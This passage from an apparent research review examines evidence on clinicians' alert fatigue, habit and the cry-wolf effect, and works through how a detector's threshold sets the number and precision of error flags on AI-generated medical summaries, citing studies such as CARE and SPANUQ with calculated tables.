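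Until early 2019, physicians responded to the alert in 50% to 60% of visits each month. In June 2019, the average number of other reminders in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then declined gradually over many months, starting before a major software upgrade that November and before the Covid-19 shutdown in March 2020.

Physicians' response rates varied more with the number of reminders they had seen recently than with the number in the same visit. Physicians who had seen fewer than 125 reminders in the previous 90 days had an adjusted response rate of 39%. The rate was 42% for those who had seen 125 to 333, 32% for 334 to 720, and 20% for more than 720. The rate was 35% when no other reminder appeared in the visit and 30% when three or more others did.

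The researchers chose these boundaries to divide the visits into four equal groups, and the response could have started to fall anywhere between them. The boundary at about 333 reminders in 90 days, or roughly four a day, therefore doesn't show where a designer should set a limit.

Murad and colleagues also repeated the analysis controlling for stable differences between physicians, in effect comparing each physician with himself or herself at other times. The results hardly changed. This answers the main objection to the New York study, that physicians who always ignore alerts could have created the pattern.

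Physicians saw more reminders over the same months in which they responded less, and the researchers do not list the date among their adjustments. Anything else that changed gradually, such as growing familiarity with the depression alert, would therefore look like an effect of volume. Physicians could also have treated depression properly without clicking anything, and Murad and colleagues point out that earlier work by Ancker's group found no sign of fatigue with a depression-related alert. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a large number of alerts can weaken the response to one that has not changed. The decline also resembles the lasting fall from a baseline that Ray and colleagues propose as the sign of fatigue.

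### A new record system in Boston

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston provides a more dramatic example, but it is easy to misread. On 31 May 2015 the hospital replaced its home-built record system with one from Epic, and its own short list of drug interactions with a commercial database. Interruptive interaction alerts in its outpatient clinics rose from about two per 100 orders to about 11, and acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%.

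The old system had blocked orders for the most dangerous drug combinations, so the software recorded every such alert as accepted. Epic's system, as the hospital configured it, let doctors override these alerts. The fall in acceptance from 100% resulted from removing the block and isn't evidence of how closely doctors had been reading the alerts.

Medium-severity alerts allow a fairer comparison because doctors could override them in both systems. Acceptance of these alerts fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. The commercial database contained many more interactions, and this change in mix explains some of the fall but not all of it, because acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs. It fell from 29.6% to 8.9% for the antidepressant citalopram with omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid, and from 31.7% to 17.9% for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin.

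Doctors therefore responded differently to the same warnings, but alert volume was only one of several changes. The old system showed an alert as soon as the doctor selected a drug and required a separate response for each pair of drugs. The new system showed alerts when the doctor signed the finished orders, could show several together, and let the doctor dismiss them all with one click and no explanation. The researchers thought that these differences, especially the new system's weaker distinction between severe and mild alerts, probably mattered more than the number of alerts.

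A later change at the same hospital better isolates the effect of alert volume. On 1 March 2016, the hospital hid the least severe interaction alerts and left the rest of the new system as it was. Interaction alerts fell by half, and medication alerts overall fell from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Over the next six months, acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of medium-severity alerts from 6.9% to 9.2%.

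Deleting the mildest alerts would raise the overall acceptance rate even if doctors responded to the remaining alerts as before, but it should not by itself change the rate within the other two severity levels. The rate within those levels rose by more than a third, which suggests that doctors' responses changed. There was no comparison hospital, and doctors were still getting used to a nine-month-old system, so part of the rise could have other causes.

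The change was also small in absolute terms. Of every 1,000 alerts about the most severe interactions, doctors accepted 36 more than before and still overrode 873. The result does not show that doctors had been worn down over the day. They could dismiss a whole window of alerts with one click, so hiding the mild ones may have helped simply by leaving a severe alert alone on the screen. A chart review that Ancker and colleagues cite is consistent with this explanation. It found that the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of warfarin interaction alerts was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time.

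### Switching off intermediate alerts in Baltimore

In *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019) studied a similar cut at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore. Until January 2014, the hospital's software interrupted prescribers with alerts for both intermediate and severe drug interactions. The hospital then turned off the intermediate alerts, hoping that prescribers would accept more of the remaining interaction alerts and, with fewer interruptions, more alerts of other types.

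The researchers compared the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the share of those orders that prescribers cancelled rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. One window could contain several alerts, and cancelling the order counted as accepting them all. The researchers therefore looked separately at orders that triggered only one alert, to find out which type prescribers were responding to.

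| Type of lone alert | Shown before | Accepted before | Shown after | Accepted after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |
| Other adverse reaction | 104 | 23 (22.1%) | 208 | 56 (26.9%) |
| All lone alerts | 40,139 | 2,336 (5.8%) | 30,158 | 2,424 (8.0%) |

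The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number of alerts that prescribers accepted fell by more than half, from 398 to 175. A change in the mix of alerts could explain both figures. Suppose the earlier alerts comprised 4,461 severe alerts, of which prescribers accepted 175 (3.9%), and 14,756 intermediate alerts, of which they accepted 223 (1.5%). Removing the intermediate alerts would then raise the overall rate to 3.9% even if prescribers read the severe alerts no more carefully than before.

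The true numbers probably differ somewhat, because some severe alerts that had shared a window with an intermediate alert appeared alone after the change. Knight and colleagues could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier period, and they acknowledge that comparing only severe alerts might have shown no difference.

The change in the mix of alert types also accounts for the rise in acceptance across all lone alerts, from 5.8% to 8.0%. If prescribers had accepted each type at its old rate, the new mix would still have produced 8.0% acceptance, because interaction alerts, which prescribers rarely accepted, fell from 48% to 15% of the total. Prescribers accepted 83 more interaction alerts than they would have at the old rate, but 76 fewer allergy alerts. These counts do not support Knight and colleagues' claim that better acceptance of interaction alerts explains almost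 all of the overall increase.

The duplicate and allergy alerts are the more informative part of the study. The hospital had not changed the rules that triggered them, and the same groups of staff saw them. They appeared in the same kind of window as the interaction alerts, with the same font and colour, so a prescriber had to read the window to find out which type of alert it contained. If prescribers had learned to close the window unread because they saw so many trivial interaction alerts, a large cut in those alerts should have made them more likely to read the remaining ones, and acceptance of duplicate and allergy alerts should have risen.

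Acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed at 7.7%, plus or minus half a percentage point. Acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, and the fall remained after adjusting for patient age, prescriber type and drug type. Acceptance of alerts for other adverse reactions rose, but the increase was based on few alerts and was not statistically significant.

The comparison is imperfect because the number of lone duplicate alerts grew by 4,746, mainly as a result of many having previously shared a window with an intermediate interaction alert. If prescribers rarely accepted these newly separate alerts, that could have hidden a small improvement in the rest. Hiding a one-point improvement would have required an acceptance rate of about 4% for the new ones, half the usual rate. That is possible, but it would not explain the fall in acceptance of allergy alerts, whose number hardly changed.

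The results from Boston and Baltimore can both be right. In Boston, acceptance rose for interaction alerts, the type the hospital had cut back, while in Baltimore it did not improve for the types the hospital had left alone. Doctors may judge each type of alert by its own record, so that removing trivial interaction alerts restores some trust in interaction alerts but does little for other types. If so, the accuracy of each type would matter more than the total number of interruptions.

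### Trials of alert reduction

Before-and-after studies can't rule out the effects of other changes that happened at the same time, but a randomized trial could. The trial already mentioned, in which nine intensive care units in the Netherlands limited their alerts to high-risk drug pairs, comes closest. In *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually adopts the new system, but in random order. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a group of intensive care doctors and pharmacists judged only 62% of potential interaction alerts clinically relevant.

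Among the trial's 9,887 patients, those treated under the new system received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 35.6 for the others. Adjusting for differences between units and patients reduced the gap to 12%.

The result does not isolate the effect of alert volume. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. In the other four, the new system apparently added alerts, so the 12% average combines two different changes. In addition, the main outcome was which drug combinations patients received, and that could improve even if doctors responded to each alert as they had before.

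*Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a larger cut, the removal of two types of warning, "Powerful Drugs" and "Multiple Prescriptions", that together had produced about 13,000 alerts a month. More than half of the physicians surveyed admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. Prescribing did not change significantly after the cut, which suggests that the deleted warnings had little influence on what physicians ordered. That is a good reason to delete them, but it is not evidence that physicians paid more attention to the warnings that remained. Knight and colleagues cite two other hospitals that reduced their alerts and saw no change in the share that clinicians accepted.

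Evidence from outside prescribing is more favourable to the theory. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomized trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text. For each additional message per week, the odds that recipients could recall a message's content fell by 41%. But remembering a message later is a different task from responding to one on the screen, so the effect may not be the same size for alerts.

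No trial published by 2026 seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to see many or few alerts while showing both groups the same set of important ones. Such a trial would compare how often each group acted on the valid alerts in that set. Without it, nobody can say how many alerts are too many. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users in the Design* noted the lack of evidence on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate, and later studies have not established a number.

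High alert volume probably reduces the response to some alerts, especially when they pile up over months or appear together in one window. But the cuts that hospitals have studied produced small gains at best, and much of the apparent improvement came from a change in the mix of alerts. This evidence supports removing alerts that nobody needs, but not removing useful ones in the expectation that clinicians will make up for the loss by paying closer attention to the rest.

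Designers of summary tools could make the same mistake when they test a stricter threshold. Suppose a detector flags 120 sentences, 40 of them correctly, and clinicians fix 80% of those 40 and change nothing else. They change 32 of the 120 flagged sentences, or 27%. A stricter threshold cuts the flags to 60, 30 of them correct. If clinicians still fix 80% of the correctly flagged errors, they change 24 of the 60 sentences, or 40%. Clinicians appear more attentive in the usage log, although their attention is the same and they fix eight fewer errors. The designers should instead check whether clinicians now fix more of the 30 errors flagged at both thresholds.

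## How repetition and false alarms affect the response

The results from Boston and Baltimore suggest that doctors may judge each type of alert by its own record. They must learn that record from experience, and there are two ways experience could teach them to dismiss alerts.

Doctors may dismiss alerts out of habit, or they may discount them, giving less weight to alerts from a source they have noticed is usually wrong. Both lead to fast dismissals and high override rates, so they are hard to distinguish in a usage log. If a hospital fixed its rules so that nearly every alert was right, a doctor who had been discounting alerts would start to heed them once someone explained the change, or after a few good ones. But a doctor with a habit would keep closing the window and might never notice the improvement.

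Whether the number of flags in a summary is a problem in itself depends on why clinicians dismiss them. If each flag makes clinicians more likely to dismiss the next one, they will gradually start ignoring even a very accurate detector. But if they discount flags only because of false alarms, a detector can raise many flags as long as most are right.

### A catheter alert in Singapore

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tried to measure the habit from computer logs. They studied an alert at a hospital campus in Singapore that appeared whenever a physician opened the record of a patient who had had a urinary catheter for a long time, which puts patients at risk of infection. The physician could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert. The hospital built the alert itself and introduced it in March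 2017, so the researchers could follow each physician from the first exposure.

By December 2018, 1,152 physicians had received 66,049 of these alerts and dismissed 91.2% of them. They dismissed 72.5% of all the alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one second, which is too short to read the message. The average handling time fell from 5.90 seconds for a physician's first alert to 2.43 seconds for the 60th.

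To estimate how strong each physician's habit was at any moment, the researchers used a simple learning rule:

H(t+1) = H(t) + a(x(t) − H(t))

H is the strength of the habit, from 0 to 1, x is 1 if the physician dismisses the alert and 0 otherwise, and a is the learning rate. Each dismissal closes a fixed fraction of the gap between H and 1, and each proper response closes the same fraction of the gap between H and 0. With a = 0.05, the first dismissal raises H from 0 to 0.05, the second to just under 0.10, and twenty in a row bring it to 0.64. A proper response at that point lowers it only to 0.61. Nobody knows the true learning rate, so Wang and colleagues also tried 0.01 and 0.1, with which twenty dismissals raise H to 0.18 and 0.88.

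Physicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when their H was high. A rise of one standard deviation in H went with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissal. For a physician who dismisses 91% of alerts, that would mean dismissing 94% or 95%. Like the UCLA study of the depression alert, the analysis controlled for stable differences between physicians. The pattern held at every rank, from interns to senior specialists.

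This is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because H is a running average of past dismissals that gives more weight to recent ones. Wang and colleagues report that simpler measures, such as a physician's past dismissal rate, gave similar results. They found, then, that physicians who have recently been dismissing the alert tend to dismiss it again, which would happen if they had formed a habit or if they had any lasting reason to dismiss it.

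The alert's design could easily have created such a reason. The alert stopped appearing once a physician ordered the removal or explained why the catheter should stay. If the physician dismissed it, it came back the next time a physician opened the record, and it appeared an average of 35 times per patient. A heart specialist who considered the catheter the ward team's responsibility would dismiss the alert on every visit to the record, and H would rise each time, even though the specialist had made only one decision. The researchers adjusted for how many alerts a physician had received about the same patient, but that count does not capture why the physician first dismissed the alert.

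The New York reminder study has the same ambiguity. Ancker and colleagues found that when clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time they saw it for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats that year. When they accepted the first alert, they overrode 58.4% of the repeats. That consistency could come from habit or from the same doctor applying the same reasoning to the same patient.

The shorter handling times may also reflect familiarity with the alert. Its message never changed, so a physician who had read it once could recognize it at a glance and still make a decision about the patient. The average also includes alerts that physicians answered properly, which presumably took longer. The figure for the 60th alert comes only from physicians who saw at least 60, and they may have been quick from the start. Dismissals in under one second are the hardest to explain by familiarity,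 but they made up only about one in seven of all dismissals.

Wang and colleagues say that their study does not establish habit as the cause. They also did not measure how many of the catheters should have been removed, so the study cannot show how many dismissals were mistakes.

### Habit compared with fatigue

The Singapore study took up an argument from *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017). Baysari, Tariq and colleagues proposed that overriding alerts becomes a habit over time, triggered by cues in the clinician's surroundings and repeated with little conscious intention. Researchers who judge alerts by their override rate assume that clinicians read the alerts and decide they are irrelevant, but Baysari and colleagues thought this unlikely when clinicians have too many alerts.

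Baysari (2020) describes ward rounds on which about half of the medication orders triggered at least one alert, and doctors rarely read the alerts. But whether doctors read them may depend heavily on seniority. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study from Baysari's group in which junior doctors read 78% of their alerts and senior doctors read 17%. In Singapore, however, doctors of all ranks took a similar amount of time to dismiss alerts.

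Fatigue and habit call for different remedies. If doctors dismiss alerts because they have too many to deal with, they should respond better when the number falls. But a habit can outlast the overload that started it. A habit needs a stable cue (such as a window that always looks the same), an action the doctor repeats often, and a reward (such as getting back to work). A hospital that halves its alerts but keeps the same window leaves the cue and the reward in place. Under the formula, a habit weakens only when the doctor responds differently to the cue, not through disuse, so it won't weaken in a doctor who closes every window on sight.

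Habit could therefore explain why acceptance of duplicate-drug and allergy alerts did not rise in Baltimore after the cut in interaction alerts. Prescribers may still have been closing the familiar alert window as soon as it appeared. But acceptance would also not have risen if interaction alerts had never affected how prescribers responded to the other alerts.

A better test would change an alert's colour and layout but keep its rules the same. Doctors who had been dismissing the alert out of habit should then respond more often, at least for a while, but those who had been discounting it because it was often wrong should not, since it would be no more accurate than before. Wang and colleagues recommend changing the look of alerts from time to time to counter habit, but they did not try it.

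### Whether responses to a new alert fade

If repeated exposure alone dulls clinicians' response to alerts, they should respond best to a new alert early on and less well as the months pass. Two studies looked for that pattern and reached different conclusions.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks as they received alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial that was recruiting. The response rate fell by 2.7% in each successive period. Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* adds that each period was two weeks and that the rate fell gradually from about 50% and levelled off at 35%. The decline was steeper among community physicians than among university physicians.

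Referrals to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%, even though physicians were still answering more than a third of the alerts. They may have grown tired of the work of referring, or they may have been running out of suitable patients, since those who had already joined or refused would not need another referral. If candidates were running out, the alerts were becoming less useful, and physicians had good reason to respond to fewer of them. The study took place within a randomized trial of the alerts, but the decline comes from comparing the same physicians early and late, so randomization doesn't show which explanation is right.

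Ancker and colleagues examined six reminders that the New York health centres introduced during their study. Each reminder ran for at least six months, and at least ten clinicians saw it five or more times. Responses peaked early and then dropped for only one, the 2012 flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. The drop was more likely seasonal than caused by fatigue, because more patients report late in the season that they have had the vaccine elsewhere. Responses to two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined, and the remaining three had no clear trend. The researchers concluded that their data did not support desensitization.

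That conclusion rests on monthly acceptance rates from only 46 clinicians, so random variation could have hidden a slow decline like the one in the trial alerts. The typical clinician in the study was also receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, and new reminders came in a format the clinicians already knew well. If repetition had dulled their response to that format, most of the decline would have happened before the study began.

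Together, the two studies make a rapid or inevitable loss of response unlikely. In the one that found a decline, the response rate fell by only 15 percentage points in eight months, and part of that fall may have been unrelated to repetition. Response to the depression alert at UCLA fell further, but the number of other reminders was growing at the same time. None of these studies shows that exposure to a useful alert is enough to make clinicians start dismissing it.

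### The cry-wolf effect

Discounting is easier to study than habit, because an experimenter can set how often an alarm is correct. Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for the loss of response to a source of frequent false alarms. Most of the evidence for it comes from laboratory studies of alarms like those in cockpits and control rooms.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students did a demanding computer task while coloured lights and cockpit sounds signalled alarms. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true, answering about a quarter of them when a quarter were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all the alarms or none. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation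 that seems to cover the same students, Bliss (1993) reported that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task also changed the response rate, but only modestly.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. When 25% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). People may match anyway because they are reluctant to ignore every alarm.

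Probability matching would be hard to spot in a hospital's log. In the earlier example, the clinician who dismissed nine in ten alerts at random was probability matching, but had the same override rate as the clinician who responded perfectly.

False alarms can also slow people down. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and three colleagues, summarized in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of the alarms were true, but shifted to slow responses when only 25% were true. These percentages should not be used to set a minimum precision for summary flags, because the turning point presumably depends on the consequences of a delay and what else people have to do.

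Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students. The students played operators in a chemical plant, where about six containers a minute passed a checkpoint and an alarm system marked each one with a red or green light. When the light was red, they could send the container back for rework or let it pass. They also had to solve a stream of arithmetic problems at the same time, and they earned money for doing well at both tasks. Five groups had alarms with a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%.

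In the first experiment, the 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time answered about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time answered almost all of them. But individual students varied widely. Among the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly every one.

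The researchers varied precision by changing how many containers were faulty, so the more accurate alarms were also more frequent. The system caught 80% of faulty containers and raised false alarms on 40% of good ones. These rates imply that about 42 of every 100 containers set off an alarm in the group with 10% precision and about 73 in the group with 90%. The students who saw the most alarms were therefore among the most responsive. At least in a session of under half an hour, accuracy affected the response far more than the number of alarms did.

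### When people can check an alarm

Unlike those students, a clinician who sees a flag in a summary can check it against the record. The other three experiments gave participants a similar option. In the second, 80 students could call up an image that always showed whether the container was really faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Students checked most alarms even when nine in ten were false, and none ignored nearly all of them, as many had in the first experiment. Only two of the 32 students in the two groups with the least accurate alarms ignored more than half of their alarms in the second half of the session. Students also ignored fewer alarms with practice, whereas one would expect them to ignore more if false alarms were training them to dismiss them.

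Checking alarms reduced the amount of arithmetic students completed. In the three groups whose alarms were right half the time or less, students completed an average of 61 problems, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Oddly, students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when the precision was 10%, but on only 87% when it was 90%. When alarms were usually right, students often sent the container back without checking, and so they acted on some of the false alarms.

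A third experiment made each check longer, about 14 seconds, and the 60 participants checked only slightly less. A heavier workload brought back the cry-wolf effect in the fourth experiment, which gave another 60 students a third task to do at the same time. The 12 students whose alarms had 10% precision ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. But at 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

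The effect of false alarms on people's willingness to check also seems to depend on what they think is at stake. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, had 72 students look for the number 3 in a blurred picture with help from an imperfect detector. They could look again if they accepted a small penalty. Half were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. When the detector was prone to false alarms, students who thought they were screening for cancer looked again more often than any other group, and those who thought they were sorting tissue looked again least often.

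These experiments are encouraging for summary flags, but their conditions were easier than those in a clinic. Manzey and colleagues told participants exactly how accurate their alarms were. Every check gave a definite answer, and sessions lasted minutes, whereas clinicians would see flags for months. A clinician who looks up a flagged sentence may have to search several notes and may still be unsure. The experiment with the extra task is probably the closest to a busy clinic.

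### Predictions for frequent and rare flags

Suppose one detector raises ten flags a day for each clinician and is right 80% of the time, while another raises one a day and is right 20% of the time. The table shows the results of the habit formula, with a = 0.05, for a clinician who starts with no habit, fixes every correctly flagged error and dismisses every false flag.

| | Frequent, usually right | Rare, usually wrong |
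|---|---:|---:|
| Flags per day | 10 | 1 |
| False flags per day | 2 | 0.8 |
| Average H after 20 working days | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Average H after 100 working days | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The detector that flags more often raises more than twice as many false flags, yet it produces a weaker habit of dismissal. H settles at the share of flags that the clinician dismisses, and the number of flags affects only how quickly it gets there. A daily limit on flags would favour the detector that flags less often, even though it encourages dismissal more.

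The prediction changes if clinicians start skipping correct flags because they are short of time. Twenty skipped flags in a row bring H to 0.64, which takes two days at ten flags a day and four weeks at one a day. Frequent flags are therefore riskier in a clinic where people have no time to check them, even if the flags are accurate.

The formula was designed for a window that a physician either answers or dismisses, so it fits flags imperfectly. Under the formula, a clinician who looks up a flagged sentence, finds it correct and leaves it alone has "dismissed" the flag. But this clinician is repeatedly checking, which could itself become a habit. It would make more sense to set x to 1 only when the clinician skips the check. False flags would then not build a habit of dismissal in a clinician who checks them all, and the habit would begin with the first flags that a clinician is too busy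 to look up.

Discounting is also a reason to prefer accurate flags, but the risk is different. Clinicians should keep responding to frequent flags that are usually right, but they may stop checking them, as the students often did when flags had 90% precision. They might then delete or rewrite correct sentences in a summary because of a false flag, and two false flags a day would give them many opportunities to do so.

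Clinicians could start discounting the rare flags after very few examples. If each flag has a 20% chance of being right, about a third of clinicians will see five false flags before any correct one, and some will reasonably conclude that the detector is useless. Whether they then ignore it probably depends on how easy a flag is to check and how busy they are. One flag a day takes little time to look up, so a clinician with a quiet schedule might keep checking. The laboratory results suggest that checking flags this inaccurate would be among the first tasks clinicians drop under pressure.

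## How a detector's threshold sets the number and accuracy of flags

Clinicians will probably respond best to flags that are few and usually right, but a designer can't choose the number and accuracy of flags separately. Once a hospital has a summarizer and a detector, the main control left is the detector's threshold, and moving it changes both.

### The precision formula

Suppose a model writes N sentences and a share b of them, the base rate, are wrong. A detector with recall r flags r × b × N of the wrong sentences. If it flags a share f of all sentences, it raises f × N flags. Precision is the first number divided by the second, and N cancels out:

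precision = base rate × recall ÷ share of sentences flagged

In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, this gives 0.05 × 0.80 ÷ 0.12, or 33%.

The share of sentences flagged has two parts, the wrong sentences that the detector catches and the correct ones that it flags by mistake:

share flagged = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-flag rate

The false-flag rate is the share of correct sentences that the detector flags. In the example, it was 80 of 950, or 8.4%. The threshold sets both the recall and the false-flag rate, and a better detector has higher recall at the same false-flag rate. The base rate, which is the share of sentences that contain errors, depends on the summarizer and on what counts as an error.

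The next table uses the example's detector, with 80% recall and an 8.4% false-flag rate, and changes only the summarizer's base rate of errors. The lowest base rate is the one Asgari and colleagues found in GPT-4's notes.

| Base rate | Share of sentences flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 22.7% | 70% |
| 5% | 12.0% | 33% |
| 1.47% | 9.5% | 12% |

Between the second row and the third, errors fall by 71% but flags fall by only 21%, because most flags were already on correct sentences and a better summarizer writes slightly more of those. If a hospital upgraded its summarizer and kept its detector, only one in eight of the flags clinicians see would be correct, instead of one in three. To get back to one in three at the same recall, the detector's false-flag rate would have to fall from 8.4% to 2.4%.

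### What a looser threshold adds

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one detector at several thresholds. The detector uses a language model's internal activity to score how doubtful each claim in the model's answer is. The answers were mostly to general-knowledge questions, not about patients. The detector performs well. Given a doubtful claim and a sound one, it gives the doubtful one the higher score about 94% of the time, judged by labels from the same automated process that supplied its training data.

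Human annotators also checked 2,000 claims and found 18.6% of them false. Zhang and colleagues report how many false claims remain after the most doubtful 20%, 40% or 60% are set aside. If the claims set aside are treated as flagged, those figures give the recall and precision at each threshold. The last column shows the precision of only the flags added each time the threshold is loosened.

| Claims flagged | False claims among the rest | Recall | Precision of all flags | Precision of the added flags |
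|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 10.5% | 55% | 51% | 51% |
| 40% | 7.9% | 75% | 35% | 18% |
| 60% | 6.3% | 86% | 27% | 11% |

Doubling the flags from 20% to 40% of claims raises recall by 20 percentage points, but only 18% of the added flags are correct. Picking claims at random would find errors about as often, since 18.6% of all claims are false. The average precision of 35% therefore overstates the accuracy of the added flags.

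These figures also come from text with far more errors than most medical summaries. At the strictest of the three thresholds, the detector's precision would be 19% instead of 51% if only 5% of claims were false and its recall and false-flag rate stayed the same.

### How CARE picks a threshold

CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built for medical summaries, caps the share of summaries that contain a missed error, meaning an unsupported sentence that isn't flagged. It flags a sentence if its support score, the average of the checking model's five labels, is at or below a threshold. To set that threshold, the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5, label the sentences in a set of sample summaries, and treated its labels as correct. They then chose the lowest threshold that met the cap. If k of n samples contain a missed error, (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) must not exceed the cap. With 99 samples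 and a cap of 15%, for example, up to 14 may contain one. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next summary will contain one too. The cap then holds on average for new summaries, provided they resemble the samples.

The cap applies to whole summaries, so the recall needed to meet it depends on how many errors a summary contains. A discharge summary in the study had about 36 sentences, three of them unsupported. If the detector caught each error independently, it would need a recall of about 95% to catch all three in 85% of summaries. A visit note had only about 1.2 unsupported sentences, so a lower recall was enough.

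At the 15% cap, CARE flagged between 8% and 24% of summary sentences, or 1.0 to 8.1 per document, and caught 83% to 95% of the unsupported ones. The table shows the four clinical document types. Its last two columns are calculated from the published figures using the precision formula, not taken from the paper.

| Type of summary | Sentences flagged | Flags per summary | Recall | Precision (calculated) | False flags per summary (calculated) |
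|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Visit notes | 13.7% | 3.7 | 87.5% | 28% | 2.7 |
| Hospital courses | 13.5% | 2.3 | 85.7% | 39% | 1.4 |
| Radiology reports | 24.4% | 1.2 | 82.9% | 22% | 0.9 |
| Discharge summaries | 22.6% | 8.1 | 94.9% | 36% | 5.2 |

For visit notes, where 4.4% of sentences were unsupported, the calculation is 0.044 × 0.875 ÷ 0.137. The share of unsupported sentences was 8.5% for discharge summaries and between 6% and 7% for the other two types. The fifth set of documents, abstracts of biomedical research articles, averaged one flag each, and at least 49% of those flags were correct.

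Between 61% and 78% of the flags on clinical summaries were false, even though the detector caught most errors. The other 22% to 39% were correct, a better rate than for the alerts in Seoul, where 7% were appropriate. That rate is also close to the 30% precision at which most students in Manzey and colleagues' study kept checking alarms under a heavy workload, although their checks took seconds and always gave a definite answer.

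Radiology reports have the lowest precision partly because CARE flags more of their sentences than the cap requires. Only 5.7% of reports had a missed error, compared with the permitted 15%. The extra flags are probably due to coarse scores. All five labels agreed for 84% of radiology sentences, so most sentences scored exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. Lowering the threshold slightly from 0.5 would have removed the flag from every sentence labelled partly supported all five times, so CARE could not remove just a few of those flags.

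### False flags that no threshold removes

One of the study's visit notes, for a 58-year-old man with heart failure, shows how a stricter threshold can remove correct flags along with false ones. CARE flagged six of the note's 33 sentences, and two of those flags matched the GPT-5 labels. One of the two was on an instruction to monitor blood pressure and report changes, which had a support score of 0.10. The other was on a statement that a nurse would come in to review his medicines, which scored 0.50.

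The lowest score in the note, 0.00, belonged to a sentence about scheduling a follow-up appointment, which GPT-5 had labelled as supported. Any threshold low enough to remove that false flag would also remove both correct flags. The other false flags scored 0.10, 0.50 and 0.50, each tied with a correct flag.

The GPT-5 labels may also be wrong. The false flag that scored 0.10 was on a sentence saying that the patient would be monitored for changes and would report concerns to the physician. GPT-5 labeled this sentence supported but labeled the blood pressure instruction, which makes nearly the same claim, unsupported. If the monitoring sentence was also unsupported, three of the six flags were correct, not two. Errors in the labels would affect the precisions too, because they were calculated using GPT-5's labels as the truth.

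Two clinicians annotated 46 sampled visit notes, hospital courses and radiology reports, and CARE had flagged 88% of the sentences they identified as hallucinated. This recall is somewhat reassuring, but most of the documents had also been used to set the thresholds, so recall might be lower on new ones.

The labels matter even more with a different summarizer. The table covers summaries by Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024. When Bedi and colleagues switched to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini and set the thresholds again, CARE flagged 37% to 62% of sentences in visit notes and hospital courses. In visit notes written by GPT-5, it caught 99% of the unsupported sentences but still missed at least one in 13.5% of the notes. Both figures can be true only if the notes with misses contained about 13 or more unsupported sentences each.

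GPT-5 probably didn't invent that much. The researchers suggest that newer models write more sentences that the checking model labels as only partly supported. The checking model's instructions put reasonable inferences in that category. If the GPT-5 labels were similarly strict, much of the increase comes from counting such inferences as errors. A clinic that accepts ordinary clinical inferences in its summaries would consider most of these flags false, regardless of the precision the formula gives.

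### The same cap with different detectors

A weak detector can meet the same cap on missed errors as a strong one if it flags enough sentences. Bedi and colleagues tested several detectors on the hospital courses, resetting the threshold for each. Some detectors were older, smaller models, such as an inference model trained to decide whether one passage follows from another. The precision figures are again calculated from the published results.

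| Detector | Sentences flagged | Flags per summary | Recall | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.5% | 2.3 | 85.7% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.5% | 2.5 | 88.7% | 38% |
| Inference model (DeBERTa) | 61.2% | 10.4 | 81.2% | 8% |
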